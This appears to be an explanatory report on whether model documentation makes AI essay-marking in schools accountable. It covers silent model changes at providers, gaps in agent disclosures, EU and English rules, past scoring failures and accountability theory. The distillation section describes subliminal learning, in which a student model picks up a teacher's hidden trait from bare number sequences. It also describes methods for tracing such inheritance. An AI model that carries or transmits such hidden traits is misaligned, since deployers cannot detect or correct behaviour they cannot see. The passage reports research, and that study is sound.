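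The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method could not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

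Only about a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provide these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses inputs for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks. The test found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days.

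On 29 January 2026, according to its public change log, Together AI began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A vendor that had written the old model's name into its essay-marking software and never read the log would have kept marking essays without knowing that the model had changed.

Hidden instructions can also change while the model stays the same. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X in three incidents. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

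### What makers of AI agents disclose

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. The vendor might turn its marking tool into an agent that fetches essays from the school's website, checks their sources online and enters the marks. A test of the model alone would not show whether the agent entered the marks for the right pupils.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). For agents that automate business tasks, the share of entries with no information was 66%.

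| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Published results of ability tests | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nearly all 30 agents used GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer could often read a long card about the model but not one about the agent. For example, HubSpot, which lets businesses build agents from templates, named the company that had tested its product's security but did not publish the methods or results.

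Companies may have run tests even where the Index has no information about them. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They also excluded agents built for a single field, such as marking agents. Smaller companies that make such products may well disclose even less, but the Index has no evidence to confirm this.

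### Undisclosed descent

A model can also inherit behaviour from another model not named in its model card. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Many model cards omit this relationship, and Chae and colleagues call the omission the "hidden heritage problem".

Even a prominent company may release a model without saying which model it was built on. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, released a model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into the final model. The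 Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) first covered the model's price and test scores and added Kimi in an update. Cursor later published its training method, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the extra training data for the next version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

Cursor started from Kimi's weights, so any faults in them could carry over directly. Distillation can pass on faults too. Suppose the developer of the marking tool's model trained it on essays marked by an older model that took off marks for every missing "the". The new model would probably learn to do the same. If its card mentioned only "synthetic data", the vendor would have no particular reason to check. Ordinary test scores might not reveal the problem either. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change a model's social biases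 in ways that standard performance measures miss.

A student model, which is trained on another model's output, can sometimes pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it generate thousands of number sequences. They removed everything but the numbers from its output and trained a student on those numbers. In one experiment, the animal was a wolf and the student was trained with its default system prompt. When it was tested with the same prompt, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Without a system prompt in the test, the share never exceeded about 13%.

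The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the student model's weights instead of a small set of additional ones. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it does not occur when the teacher and student come from different base models. Subliminal learning is therefore probably a smaller danger for the marking tool than plain imitation of a harsh marker. Even so, someone could read all the training data and still miss a trait inherited this way.

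Researchers have begun to trace such inheritance. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recovered hidden animal preferences from the changes in a student's weights, without knowing what to look for. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a way to get evidence of which teacher a model imitated, by comparing the probabilities that different models assign to its sentences. The vendor can't see the closed model's weights and may not be able to get the probabilities, so it would learn more by testing the tool for the penalty it is worried about, wherever that came from.

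### What could make last year's test invalid

Any of these changes could alter the marks while the tool looked the same to teachers:

- The developer updates the model, and the new version pays less attention to the instruction to ignore grammar.
- The company running the model compresses it, and some essays on the border between a 3 and a 4 now get a 3.
- The developer starts sending short requests to a cheaper model. Pupils who are new to English tend to write less, so this affects them most.
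- The vendor puts the full marking guide in its prompt, which can make scores less accurate for English learners, as Kucia and colleagues found.
- The vendor fine-tunes the model on essays from a district with few second-language writers.
- The district uploads new sample essays, all by native speakers.
- A new filter blocks essays about violence, including a refugee's account of a war.
- The vendor adds a program that corrects spelling before marking and sometimes guesses the wrong word.

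A change to the tool could also make the marking fairer, but the district can't rely on the old result until someone has tested the tool again.

### What the remedies cost a small district

The vendor can ask for a fixed version, a dated copy of the model that the developer promises not to change. This costs almost nothing to set up. Encouragingly, Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the OpenAI endpoints they monitored, at least one of which was a dated version. But the vendor's prompt, the filters and the sample essays can still change, and the vendor must switch versions when the developer eventually retires the old one. A downloaded open-weight model avoids this forced switch, but few small districts have the hardware and staff to run one.

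Change logs are free, but somebody has to read both the developer's and the vendor's. The logs are often incomplete, as developers' low scores in Abraham and Bucknall's comparison suggest. They also can't include faults the company hasn't noticed. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

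A notice clause in the contract could require the vendor to tell the district 30 days before it changes the model, the prompt or the training. Getting this clause mainly takes bargaining power, which a small district may not have unless it negotiates jointly with other districts. The vendor would need a similar promise from the developer, because it can't give notice of changes it hasn't been told about. Even with notice, the district would know only that something will change, not how the change will affect the marks.

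Repeating the test covers every layer, including undisclosed ones. The district could keep a fixed set of 200 essays, half of them by second-language writers, and have two teachers mark each one. At ten minutes an essay, the marking takes about 67 hours, but the district has to repeat it only if the marking guide changes. It can then run the same essays through the tool every term and compare the new marks with the teachers' marks and the tool's earlier ones.

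A full run costs about $1.80 in computing if each essay, with its instructions and marking guide, comes to 2,200 tokens and the tool writes 200 tokens in reply, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A model that reasons at length before marking would cost several times more. The vendor could also run the automatic monitoring that Chauvin and colleagues developed, for an estimated 52 cents or less per endpoint per year. This would show when the model had changed, but not whether its marks had become less fair.

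The set should not be too small. Suppose that the difference between an essay's old and new marks has a standard deviation of 0.8. The margin of error for the average change is then roughly:

2 × 0.8 / √100 = 0.16 of a mark for 100 essays

2 × 0.8 / √20 = 0.36 of a mark for 20 essays

With 100 essays by second-language writers, the district could detect an average fall of 0.3, but with only 20 it could not distinguish such a fall from chance. A district with few second-language pupils could pool essays with neighbouring districts. The district should also make sure the vendor does not train on the test essays, because doing so could inflate the results.

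Even testing every term leaves gaps. If the tool passed in September and failed in January, the district would not know which of the marks in between to trust. It could narrow this down if the vendor recorded the model and prompt versions with every mark.

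## AI decisions in schools and universities

Starting in December 2027, the EU AI Act will give schools their own duties when they use AI to judge pupils. England already has standards for companies that sell AI to schools, but they are guidance, not law. Neither set of rules applied to most of the best-documented failures in education, several of which involved software much simpler than a foundation model.

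### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

*Annex III* of the law, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four high-risk uses of AI in education: admitting or assigning people to institutions, evaluating what they have learned, assessing what level of education they should receive, and monitoring them for cheating during tests.

In May 2026 the Commission published the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help companies and schools apply such categories. The draft binds nobody, and the final version is due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The European Commission also gives worked examples for education, including these:

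| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Software that judges whether applicants are eligible | A chatbot that answers questions about how to apply |
| Assessment | A tool that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation | An app that corrects learners' pronunciation for their own benefit |
| Placement | A tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | A tool that suggests courses to students who are planning their own studies |
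| Monitoring | Software that watches candidates during an exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

The marking tool is therefore high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade. The vendor couldn't easily avoid this classification by calling the marks provisional, because the Commission's high-risk examples include a learning assistant whose reports teachers consult when deciding end-of-year grades.

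Some of the Commission's distinctions are hard to defend. The Act exempts systems that do only a minor task, such as improving work a person has already finished, unless they profile people. The Commission applies this exemption to software that analyses a student's typing and mouse movements after a human invigilator becomes suspicious. Yet EU law defines profiling to include automated analysis of someone's behaviour, and the Commission says a program that assigns pupils to schools by address and siblings profiles them. The software's report could also persuade the invigilator to open an investigation.

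### What a school must do as a deployer

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a district that used a high-risk marking tool would have to:

- follow the vendor's instructions and monitor how the tool performs
- put people with suitable training and authority in charge of overseeing it
- make sure that any data it controls, such as sample essays, is relevant and representative enough
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
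- tell pupils that it uses the tool in decisions about them
- suspend the tool, and alert the vendor and the authorities, if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A public authority must also check that the tool is in an EU database, and may not use it otherwise.

The duty on data could help the pupil in the marking case. If the district had uploaded sample essays by native speakers only, it would struggle to argue that they represented its pupils. But Article 26 doesn't require the district to test the tool on its own pupils' work. It requires monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the monitoring will be thin if the vendor's instructions are. Six months is also a short time to keep records, since a pupil who disputes a September mark the following June might find that nobody has kept the record.

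Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the district would have to describe the groups the tool is likely to affect, the specific harms they might suffer, and its own arrangements for oversight and complaints. This is the closest the Act comes to making a school consider second-language writers before it buys a tool. However, the district would base its account of the risks partly on information from the vendor.

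### When a school becomes a provider

A provider has much heavier duties than a deployer, including technical documentation, risk management and a formal assessment of the system. The vendor is the marking tool's provider because it sells the tool under its own name. As the text from Osborne Clarke shows, Article 25 would transfer that role to the district if it did any of the following:

- put its own name on a high-risk tool, for example by relabelling it as the district's marking service
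- modified a high-risk tool substantially
- changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it became high-risk.

A district could change an AI tool's purpose without noticing. If a vendor sells its tool only for practice essays and the district starts using the marks to decide who enters an advanced course, the district might count as the provider. The same could happen if it told teachers to mark final essays with an ordinary chatbot.

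The original provider must help the new provider by handing over documentation, describing known faults and giving access for tests, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A line such as "not for final grades" in the vendor's model card might therefore protect pupils if the district follows it, but a district that ignores it might lose its claim to the vendor's help.

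Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The vendor's agreement with the developer would have to specify the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. This goes further than Annex XII's general minimum because the parties can tailor the agreement to marking. A small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get much, though the AI Office may publish model terms it could use.

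### How the 2026 amendments postponed these duties

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them for education until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law firm notes that many of the technical standards companies need to follow are still unfinished. That is a fair reason for some delay, since a vendor can't show that it meets an unfinished standard. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that businesses had complained about red tape, and that critics saw the changes as giving in to large technology companies.

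The amendments also softened an existing duty on schools and vendors, which must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Under *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the rules cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public school district could therefore wait until 2030 for the full protections, while a private school using an unchanged tool might never get them. It is unclear whether replacing the foundation model inside a tool would always count as a significant design change, and a vendor would have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

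### What England and US states ask for

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out England's product safety standards, last updated on 19 January. They apply to products that schools can buy now, including tools that mark pupils' work. Where a standard depends on a company further up the supply chain, the supplier that deals with the school must make sure that it is met. The table compares the standards with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems:

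| Subject | AI Act, from December 2027 | England's standards, now |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Vendor states it in the instructions | Vendor states it, with the learners' age and any special needs |
| Evidence | Vendor states how accurate the tool is | Vendor supports any claims with "robust and transparent evidence" |
| New versions | New assessment after a substantial change | Safety tests before release |
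| Records | Logs for at least six months | Logs of prompts and responses, for products that learners use |
| Complaints | Public bodies plan for them, and some pupils can demand an explanation | Vendor has a formal procedure for safety complaints |
| Legal force | Binding | Guidance |

England's standards call for testing with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users", which makes them better than the Act on one point that matters to pupils. A district could reasonably ask the vendor for results on second-language writers on that basis. But the parts on purpose, testing and governance don't call on the vendor to name its foundation model, publish results by group or tell schools when the model changes. The standard on logs applies to products that learners use, so it may not cover a marking tool that only teachers see.

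Most US states have guidance on AI for schools, and a few require schools to set their own policies. Ohio's 2025 budget law gave public school districts until July 2026 to adopt an AI policy, and a 2024 Tennessee law requires school boards and public universities to have one. These laws concern how schools use AI more than what vendors disclose, so a district in either state could comply without knowing which model grades its students' essays.

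### What vendors tell schools

Evidence on what education vendors disclose is thin, and much of it comes from the vendors themselves. Teachmate (2026), which sells AI tools for teachers and says 2,300 schools use them, published a table explaining how it meets each of England's safety standards. Its chief executive and technology chief had worked with the government to develop those standards. Oak National Academy, which makes free lesson materials, goes further and says its tools exceed the standards (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*). These statements give schools something specific to question, but they are the providers' own assessments.

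What the standards require in practice is not yet settled. The University of Oxford and the Department for Education are still collecting examples, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government was making sure that companies tell schools and parents about AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace. The minister replied by pointing to the same standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026). If schools can't tell whether a product they already use contains AI, they are unlikely to know which model it contains.

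Vendors of marking tools publish accuracy figures. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) reports that CoGrader's tool came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers from Texas state tests, with a larger error on about 30. But coming within one point is easy on a short scale. If a test scores essays from 0 to 5 and 90% of them deserve a 2, 3 or 4, a program that gave every essay a 3 without reading it would be within one point 90% of the time. The district should ask how often the tool matched the official score exactly, both overall and for second-language writers.

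AI marking errors can also go in either direction. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did, whereas Kucia and colleagues found that models marked English learners' essays too low. Such studies differ in their models, prompts and pupils, so a district needs its own error figures.

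### Documented failures

Many of the cases that people cite in debates about AI in schools did not involve foundation models:

| Case | Type of system | Foundation model? |
|---|---|---|
| Houston teacher ratings, 2011–15 | Statistical model | No |
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Statistical model | No |
| Texas state tests, since 2023 | Automated scoring engine | The state says it is not generative AI |
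| Massachusetts state tests, 2025 | AI scoring based on essays marked by people | Unclear |
| AI-writing detectors, since 2023 | Various classifiers | Some |
| Los Angeles chatbot, 2024 | Chatbot for pupils and parents | Yes |

#### Houston's teacher ratings

The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings by dividing each teacher's estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorting the results into five bands. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest band. For example, a teacher with an estimated effect of −3 would score −2.1 and fall into the lowest band if the standard error were 1.4, but would score −1.9 and fall into a higher band if it were 1.6.

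For several years, test results made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal, and the district set targets for removing teachers with low ratings, so a small mistake in the calculation could matter a great deal. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes a system that nobody outside SAS could check. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which admitted that it never audited the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any teacher.

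The court refused to throw out the teachers' claim that this denied them a fair procedure. The case was settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers had no independent way to test or challenge them.

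Better documents would have helped, but teachers needed the data and calculations behind their own scores, not just a general description of the method. Even these would have shown only whether SAS had followed its formula correctly. The court treated whether the formula measured good teaching as a separate question. It is also unclear whether the ruling would help pupils, because it rested on the constitutional protection of teachers' jobs.

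#### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, schools in England submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked pupils in each subject. The exam boards then calculated grades from the ranking, the school's past results and its current pupils' earlier attainment, as *Grading gaps in summer 2020* explains. If the calculation gave a school two A grades in chemistry, the pupils ranked first and second would get them. The pupil ranked third would get a B, even if the teacher had predicted an A and the pupil would have earned one in the exam.

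The exams regulator, Ofqual, documented this thoroughly. It published a 319-page interim report on results day, 13 August, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020). Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compared results by social background and found similar levels of adjustment across groups. Even so, the system "did not command public confidence", according to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. Four days after results day, the government announced that pupils would get the higher of the calculated grade and the school's prediction, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

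Publishing the full report earlier might have let critics find problems before pupils lost university places. More detail would not have helped much, since pupils could already understand the basic rule. They objected to it because it let other people's past results limit their own.

#### Errors in automated essay scoring

Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests in December 2023. The engine scores every answer and then sends at least 25% of them to people, according to the Texas Education Agency. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that schools asked for 2,758 reading tests to be rescored in spring 2024 and 64,489 in spring 2026. People did all the rescoring in 2026 and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one in five.

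Human markers had originally given 42% of the raised scores. If people marked a quarter of all answers, their scores were roughly twice as likely as the engine's to be among those corrected. That doesn't prove the engine is more accurate, because it passes low-confidence answers to people, and schools choose which tests to send back. Schools tend to pick scores that look too low, and a second marker will raise some of those by chance. To compare the engine with people, Texas would need to rescore a random sample without showing the markers the original scores.

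Other results from Texas are just as hard to interpret. In Dallas, scores rose on 35% of the 5,420 tests the district sent back for rescoring in 2025, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). On the state's separate test for English learners, reviewers raised 9% of the speaking scores they checked in one year and 13% the year before, The Texas Tribune found. These pupils are the most like the one in the marking case, but the figures cover only speaking scores that somebody had questioned, not essays.

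Texas does publish technical documents. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* discusses reprogramming the engine with human scores while testing is still under way, so a parent might want to know which version scored a child's essay. But corrections rose because superintendents had heard from each other and from the press that they could ask for a review, the director of a Texas school accountability centre told Menchaca. A plain notice about how to appeal would probably have helped families more than another technical report. Families also need to know that a review costs $50 unless the score goes up (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

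In 2025, a technical fault caused an AI system to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts. A teacher in Lowell noticed that the scores did not match the pupils' work, and one essay rose from 0 to 6 out of 7 when a school official rescored it (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025).

People had also marked 10% of the Massachusetts essays as a check. If the state chose that 10% at random, the sample should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. That is only about 0.2% of the essays checked, too few to noticeably change the average agreement between human and machine scores. To find the fault, someone had to look for individual essays where the two scores were very far apart. A model card would not have revealed a fault that arose during scoring, but a log that flagged every zero given to a full-length essay might have.

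#### AI-writing detectors

Schools also use software to judge whether pupils wrote their work themselves. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of them as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American pupils. Many detectors flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of common words. The sample was small and the detectors are now old, so the 61% figure is weak evidence about current products.

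Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many students. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the 900 that students wrote themselves. It wrongly flags 18 essays, so 18% of the students it flags are innocent. If it flags 10% of the essays that second-language writers wrote themselves, and AI use is equally common among them, more than half of the second-language writers it flags are innocent.

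A good model card would have helped most in this case. With a table of false accusations by first language, schools would have known the risk before they relied on the software. Yet the AI Act may not require such documentation. The Commission's examples treat plagiarism checks on homework as outside the high-risk category, and a detector used on homework would probably fall outside it for the same reason. In the US, *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) found that few states' guidance contained concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating.

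#### The Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot that the start-up AllHere had built for pupils and parents. By June the company had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. The news site The 74 then reported that a former AllHere engineer had accused the company of putting pupils' personal details into prompts unnecessarily and sharing them with other companies. Prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors.

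Documents about the foundation model would not have exposed any of this. Checking a list of the companies that received pupils' data against the actual prompts could have tested the engineer's allegation. The district would have needed to examine AllHere's accounts to see that the company might fail.

### Why the same kind of tool can help or harm

Documentation is also a poor guide to whether an AI product will improve learning. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported very different results in 2026:

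| Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (June 2026), *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Teachers led the use of a Gemini tutor for eight weeks | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), *One Click Away* | 18 Tennessee middle schools had Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
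| Liu et al. (October 2026), *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations where students had access |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a fall of 0.37 would move a student from the middle to about the 36th.

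The trials suggest that an AI tutor's effect depends partly on how and how often pupils use it, but they don't show which tutor is best, because they involved different products, ages and subjects. In Sierra Leone teachers organised the sessions, and stronger pupils gained most. In Tennessee pupils seldom used the tutor, which is enough to explain why it added little. A developer couldn't have predicted these results in a model card, because it doesn't know how a teacher will fit the tutor into lessons or whether pupils will open it. To find out, a school has to run a trial, or at least find one from a similar school.

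### What the district could tell the pupil

The pupil who disputed the essay mark had four questions. Suppose that the district has kept its records and has tested the current version of the tool on 100 essays by second-language writers:

| The pupil's question | What the district could say | What it could not say |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person or a program decide this mark? | The tool proposed it, and a named teacher approved it | How far the proposal influenced the teacher |
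| What in my essay lowered it? | Which faults the tool listed, and whether the teacher agrees that they are there | Whether those faults produced the mark |
| Does the tool mark down people who write as I do? | How far its marks for such writers differ from teachers' marks, on average | Whether this essay lost marks for that reason, or what in the training data caused the difference |
| Who can change the result? | Who will arrange a new mark, and by when | Nothing, if the district has given someone that power |

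Almost everything in the middle column comes from the district's own records, tests and teachers. If the district has no test results, it should tell the pupil that it doesn't know whether the tool treats second-language writers fairly. It can still have teachers re-mark the essay blind.

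## Whether documentation is enough for accountability

Even if a district answered the pupil's questions honestly, it would not be accountable for the mark unless someone could judge its answers and act on them. Documents from the developer and the vendor can help that person, but there is a strong argument that they are not enough.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People use the word so loosely that Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether EU officials were accountable at all.

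Suppose the school district in the marking case has an appeals panel of teachers and parents. The definition would apply like this:

| What Bovens requires | In the marking case |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The district answers to the appeals panel |
| An obligation | The district's own rules oblige it to respond to every appeal |
| Explanation and justification of conduct | The district explains why it used the tool on this essay and how it checked the mark |
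| Questions | The panel can ask for logs and test results, and call the teacher who approved the mark |
| Judgement | The panel decides whether the district treated the pupil fairly |
| Possible consequences | The panel can change the mark or stop the district using the tool |

Consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen, for example, usually can't force an agency to change, but parliament can act on their findings.

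Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability rather than a form of it, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise information that an organisation releases to the public. For example, when a developer publishes a 200-page system card, nobody has to read it, and the developer doesn't have to answer questions from those who do.

### The argument that documents are not enough

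The argument has four premises:

1. To judge a decision, the forum must be able to learn what happened in that case.
2. A developer's documents describe its model in general.
3. Deployers can seldom verify those documents.
4. Knowledge changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it.

The conclusion doesn't depend on all four. If the panel needs facts about one essay, documents that contain only facts about the model are not enough, even if they are accurate. If the panel has no power to change a mark, even a perfect record of how the tool marked the essay would not be enough. Because the documents are hard to verify, the panel may not be able to rely on the facts about the model either.

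### Letting experts read the documents

Accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", according to Olsen's definition, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*. A panel of teachers and parents may feel unable to establish facts about a neural network, but experts could do it for them. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure laws with journalists, academics and nonprofits in mind, since these groups can turn complicated documents into usable advice. They contrast this with US federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and fail to curb predatory lending.

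Experts can explain documentation that other people don't understand, but they still depend on what has been disclosed. In Houston, even the teachers' expert could not reproduce the ratings.

A better objection is that the panel often doesn't need to know why the tool gave a mark, because teachers can re-mark the essay blind.

However, the panel would then have judged only the essay. To decide whether the district was at fault, and whether other pupils need the same correction, the panel has to know whether a teacher read the essay before approving the tool's mark, which version of the tool produced that mark, and whether the district had tested that version. These facts are mostly about what people did, so the district can record them without understanding the network. The first premise therefore seems right, as long as "what happened" doesn't have to include what happened inside the model.

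### Using general evidence in a single case

General evidence can also help in judging a particular essay's mark, especially if the district runs its own tests. Suppose teachers re-mark 100 essays by second-language writers and find that the tool's mark was one point too low on 40, correct on 50 and one point too high on 10. Before anyone rereads the pupil's essay, the chance that its mark is too low is roughly 40%. The chance is probably higher if the pupil has complained, because people tend to dispute marks that look wrong.

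That is a strong reason to re-mark the essay, but not to raise its mark automatically. If the panel added a mark to all 100 essays, it would correct 40 marks, make 50 correct marks too high, and raise ten that were already too high. The test could also justify re-marking every second-language writer's essay from that term, which the facts of one case could not.

So the limits of general information are less damaging than they first appear. But the useful information in this case came from the district's test, and the developer's documents could only have suggested what to test for.

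Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford think that even complete knowledge of a model would not be enough for accountability. *Seeing without knowing* (2018) sets out ten limits of transparency and argues that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding or governing it. They consider people and institutions part of an algorithmic system, along with code, so holding the system to account requires looking at all of them together. They also warn that a company can hide important facts in a mass of disclosed material, and that a system may change after someone inspects it.

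The marking case supports much of this. The pupil's mark may depend on whether the teacher had 30 seconds or ten minutes to check the tool's proposal, and nobody could find that out by examining the model's weights. But their argument supports looking beyond the model more than it supports no longer looking inside it, since the Houston teachers needed the data and calculations that SAS kept secret.

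### Missing reasons

For Bovens, accountability requires an actor to justify its conduct as well as describe it. Orr argues that training-data laws neglect justification, because they require developers to disclose what is in a dataset but not why they put it there. People who don't know the reasons for a choice will struggle to contest it.

Orr's examples include the crawlers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run. Outsiders don't know how these programs find pages or which they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that the methods used can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. A developer that collected text this way might get plenty of polished English but little writing by people who are still learning the language.

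Orr also objects that dataset documentation turns a messy, improvised process into a tidy story. Readers then can't tell which decisions the developer could have made differently.

The reasons missing from documentation matter most to someone judging whether a developer took enough care. Suppose English learners wrote 1% of the training data for each of two models. One developer never thought about learners. The other noticed the low share, tried adding more of their writing and found it made no difference to how the model treated learners. The two datasets could look identical in a summary, but only the second developer could justify its choice.

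The pupil would gain little from reading these reasons, but a regulator could use them. The AI Act already requires developers to give authorities, on request, the reasons for a model's main design choices. A regulator should preferably ask for notes written when the choices were made, since a developer can later make its reasons look better as easily as it can its account of the data.

### Three gaps in disclosure laws

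Shen and colleagues identify three gaps through which a disclosure law can fail:

- The specification gap lies between a law's aims and the information it requires. For example, a law may aim to prevent discrimination but let a developer describe its data as "English".
- The enforcement gap lies between what a law requires and what companies accurately disclose.
- The impact gap lies between disclosure and any improvement in how companies behave.

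Food labels illustrate the gap between requiring disclosure and enforcing it, although people who want "nutrition labels" for AI often assume that the original ones work well. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which also regulates food labels, nevertheless gave up random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Under federal law, competitors can sue over a false label but consumers cannot.

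Mexico seems to enforce its rules more strictly, and Shen and colleagues cite a report that its consumer agency withdrew thousands of wrongly labelled products. So documents can be useful if inspectors check them and can remove products from sale. The US example shows that passing a labelling law doesn't ensure that anyone will enforce it.

Inspecting AI is harder in one respect. A food inspector can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C, but nobody can use a closed model to measure how much of its training data came from English learners. What an inspector would need depends on the claim:

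| Claim in a document | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The tool agrees with teachers on 90% of essays | The district compares the tool's marks with its own teachers' marks |
| Grammar does not affect the mark | The vendor corrects the verbs in some essays and has the tool mark them again |
| English learners wrote 1% of the training data | An auditor examines a random sample of the data |
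| The developer tested for bias before release | An auditor reads the developer's internal test records |
| Data labellers received fair pay | An inspector examines pay records, or a labeller complains |

Anyone with the tool and some essays can check the claims about marks. Checking the other claims requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand evidence. Deployers can verify many of the claims that matter most to a pupil, so it is too strong to say that they can seldom verify documents.

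Penalties also have to be large enough to make developers comply. California's AB 2013 sets no penalties, so Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it through a general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books could face a far more expensive lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper.

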